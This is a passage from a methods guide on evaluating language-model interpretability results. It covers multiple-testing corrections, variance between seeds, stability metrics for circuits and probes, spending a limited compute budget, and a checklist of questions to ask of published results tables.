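- Benjamini-Hochberg finds the highest rank k at which the p-value is at most 0.05k/5, and accepts everything up to that rank. Four results survive. It limits the expected share of false positives among the accepted results to 5%, which suits a broad search for effects that somebody will test again.

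The correction has to cover all the comparisons the researchers made, including those they left out of the paper. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, partly enforces this by testing every pair of models before it returns any result.

With few seeds, it is hard to reach significance after correcting for many tests. In the worked example, method A's lead has a p-value of 0.003, which is convincing for one planned comparison but would fail a Bonferroni correction for 29 tasks, where the threshold is 0.0017. It is often better to name one main comparison in advance, such as the average over all tasks, and to present the results for single tasks as exploratory.

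Tests that treat each task as one observation avoid the problem but require many tasks. With five tasks, the common Wilcoxon signed-rank test cannot give a two-sided p-value below 0.06, even if the same method does better on every task. Bouthillier and colleagues note that machine learning papers often use only three to five datasets. With so few datasets, they point to an alternative that requires an improvement on every one and corrects for multiple tests.

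Agarwal and colleagues would drop significance tests because a yes-or-no result doesn't show the size of the effect, and a non-significant result is easily mistaken for evidence of no difference. An interval for the difference suits both supporters and critics of these tests, since readers can see the size of the difference and check whether the interval includes zero.

### Current proposals for interpretability

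In their November 2026 review of interpretability for AI safety, Barez and colleagues propose stability as one of five things to report for every method, along with faithfulness, completeness, causal validity and usefulness to people. They suggest three measures:

| Measure | Definition | Best value |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between seeds | Average similarity of the features or circuits from each pair of seeds | 1, for similarities such as the Jaccard index |
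| Sensitivity to hyperparameters | (highest score − lowest score) / mean score | 0 |
| Consistency across paraphrases | 1 − (variance of the effect / mean squared effect) | 1 |

They also ask researchers to separate the findings that recur with every seed from those that appear with only some, and to publish both.

Five seeds give ten pairs for the first measure, but the ten similarities are not independent because each seed appears in four pairs. The paraphrase measure is lenient, since an effect three times as large on one paraphrase as on another still scores 0.8.

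Sensitivity to hyperparameters depends heavily on which values the researchers tried. In CausalGym's search on the 70M model, DAS has a sensitivity of 0.31 over its three learning rates, but this would be 0.03 without the lowest rate. The linear probe has a sensitivity of 0.44 over six L2 penalty strengths, including zero, but those penalties went up to 10,000, while the learning rates differed only by a factor of ten. Sensitivity means little unless the table also gives the range of values tried, and it cannot be used to rank two methods with different kinds of hyperparameters.

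Méloux and colleagues ask only that papers on circuits report the average Jaccard index and the coefficient of variation of the circuit error over bootstrap samples, with 0.8 as a tentative threshold for the index. They also suggest that future methods could return a probability distribution over circuits instead of a single one. The set of circuits from a bootstrap is already a rough version of this, and researchers who have it can publish it without further computation.

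Barez and colleagues concede that any threshold is somewhat arbitrary and that evaluating everything they list may be too expensive for large studies.

### Spending a fixed budget

The objection that repeated runs take too much compute is serious for some experiments. According to Agarwal and colleagues, five runs on each of more than 50 Atari games take over 1,000 days on a single graphics processor. The objection is much weaker for most interpretability methods, and it hardly applies to linear probes on stored activations or to random controls.

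Researchers who cannot run more seeds should make weaker claims. With few seeds, small differences are undetectable, and the interval shows which differences are too small to detect. A single run per method can still support a conclusion if the gap is far larger than any plausible variation between seeds. On the 70M model, DAS leads the probe by 4.9 on the log odds-ratio. If the standard deviation between seeds were 0.2, three seeds per method would measure that lead to within 0.5. The two methods' selectivity differs by only 0.01, and if the standard deviation were 0.1, detecting this difference would take about 1,570 seeds per method. Running that many would be a waste, because nobody should choose a method based on so small a difference.

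A pilot study is the best first step. Running three to five seeds on a small model and bootstrapping over the test items shows roughly which source of variation is largest. The full study should then use more test items if they account for most of the variation, or more seeds if those do. If the conclusion is about a training recipe, the study should include more language models.

When a benchmark has many tasks, two seeds per task can be enough to estimate the standard deviation between seeds well. The pooled variance is the sum of the squared differences between each task's two runs, divided by twice the number of tasks. With 29 tasks, this estimates the standard deviation about as well as 30 runs on one task would, provided that the tasks are similarly noisy and their errors are independent. The pooled estimate cannot show that a particular task is unstable.

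Researchers can also repeat only part of a study. Arora and colleagues' search on the three smallest Pythia models took 25 hours and included three full runs of DAS. If DAS accounted for most of that time, running it on those models with five seeds at the chosen learning rate would take about 40 hours, a tenth of the time the main comparison took. These runs would not measure the seed variance for the 6.9B model, but they would show whether to worry about it.

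The easiest step is to save the result of every run on every test item. With those files, other people can compute paired intervals, apply the multi-bootstrap or correct for tests that the authors did not think of.

### Questions for a published table

These questions are ordered by how much damage a bad answer does, starting with the most damaging. If the first few have no good answer, the numbers after the ± sign hardly matter.

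1. What is the claim about: one released model, a training recipe, one sentence template or a whole kind of task? The runs and test items have to vary in whatever the claim generalises over.
2. Did the authors choose the layer, the settings or the seed with the same examples that produced the score? If so, the score is too high, and more seeds will not fix it.
3. Did the competing methods get a comparable search? A baseline on default settings that loses narrowly may not be worse.
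4. How does a random control or an empty circuit score? A precise difference between two methods means little if neither clearly beats chance.
5. How many runs are there, and what did each seed change? A small spread over initial weights alone says nothing about new training sentences.
6. What follows the ± sign? If the caption gives no answer, try both readings. With five seeds, a standard deviation is more than twice the standard error.
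7. Is there an interval for the difference itself? If not, look for individual scores from shared splits or test items. Overlapping intervals for two methods do not show that the methods are equally good.
8. Does the interval allow for everything that varies, including test items that share a word, a template or a swapped partner?
9. How many comparisons did the authors make, and did they single this one out before or after seeing the results?
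10. Is the difference large enough to change which method you would use?
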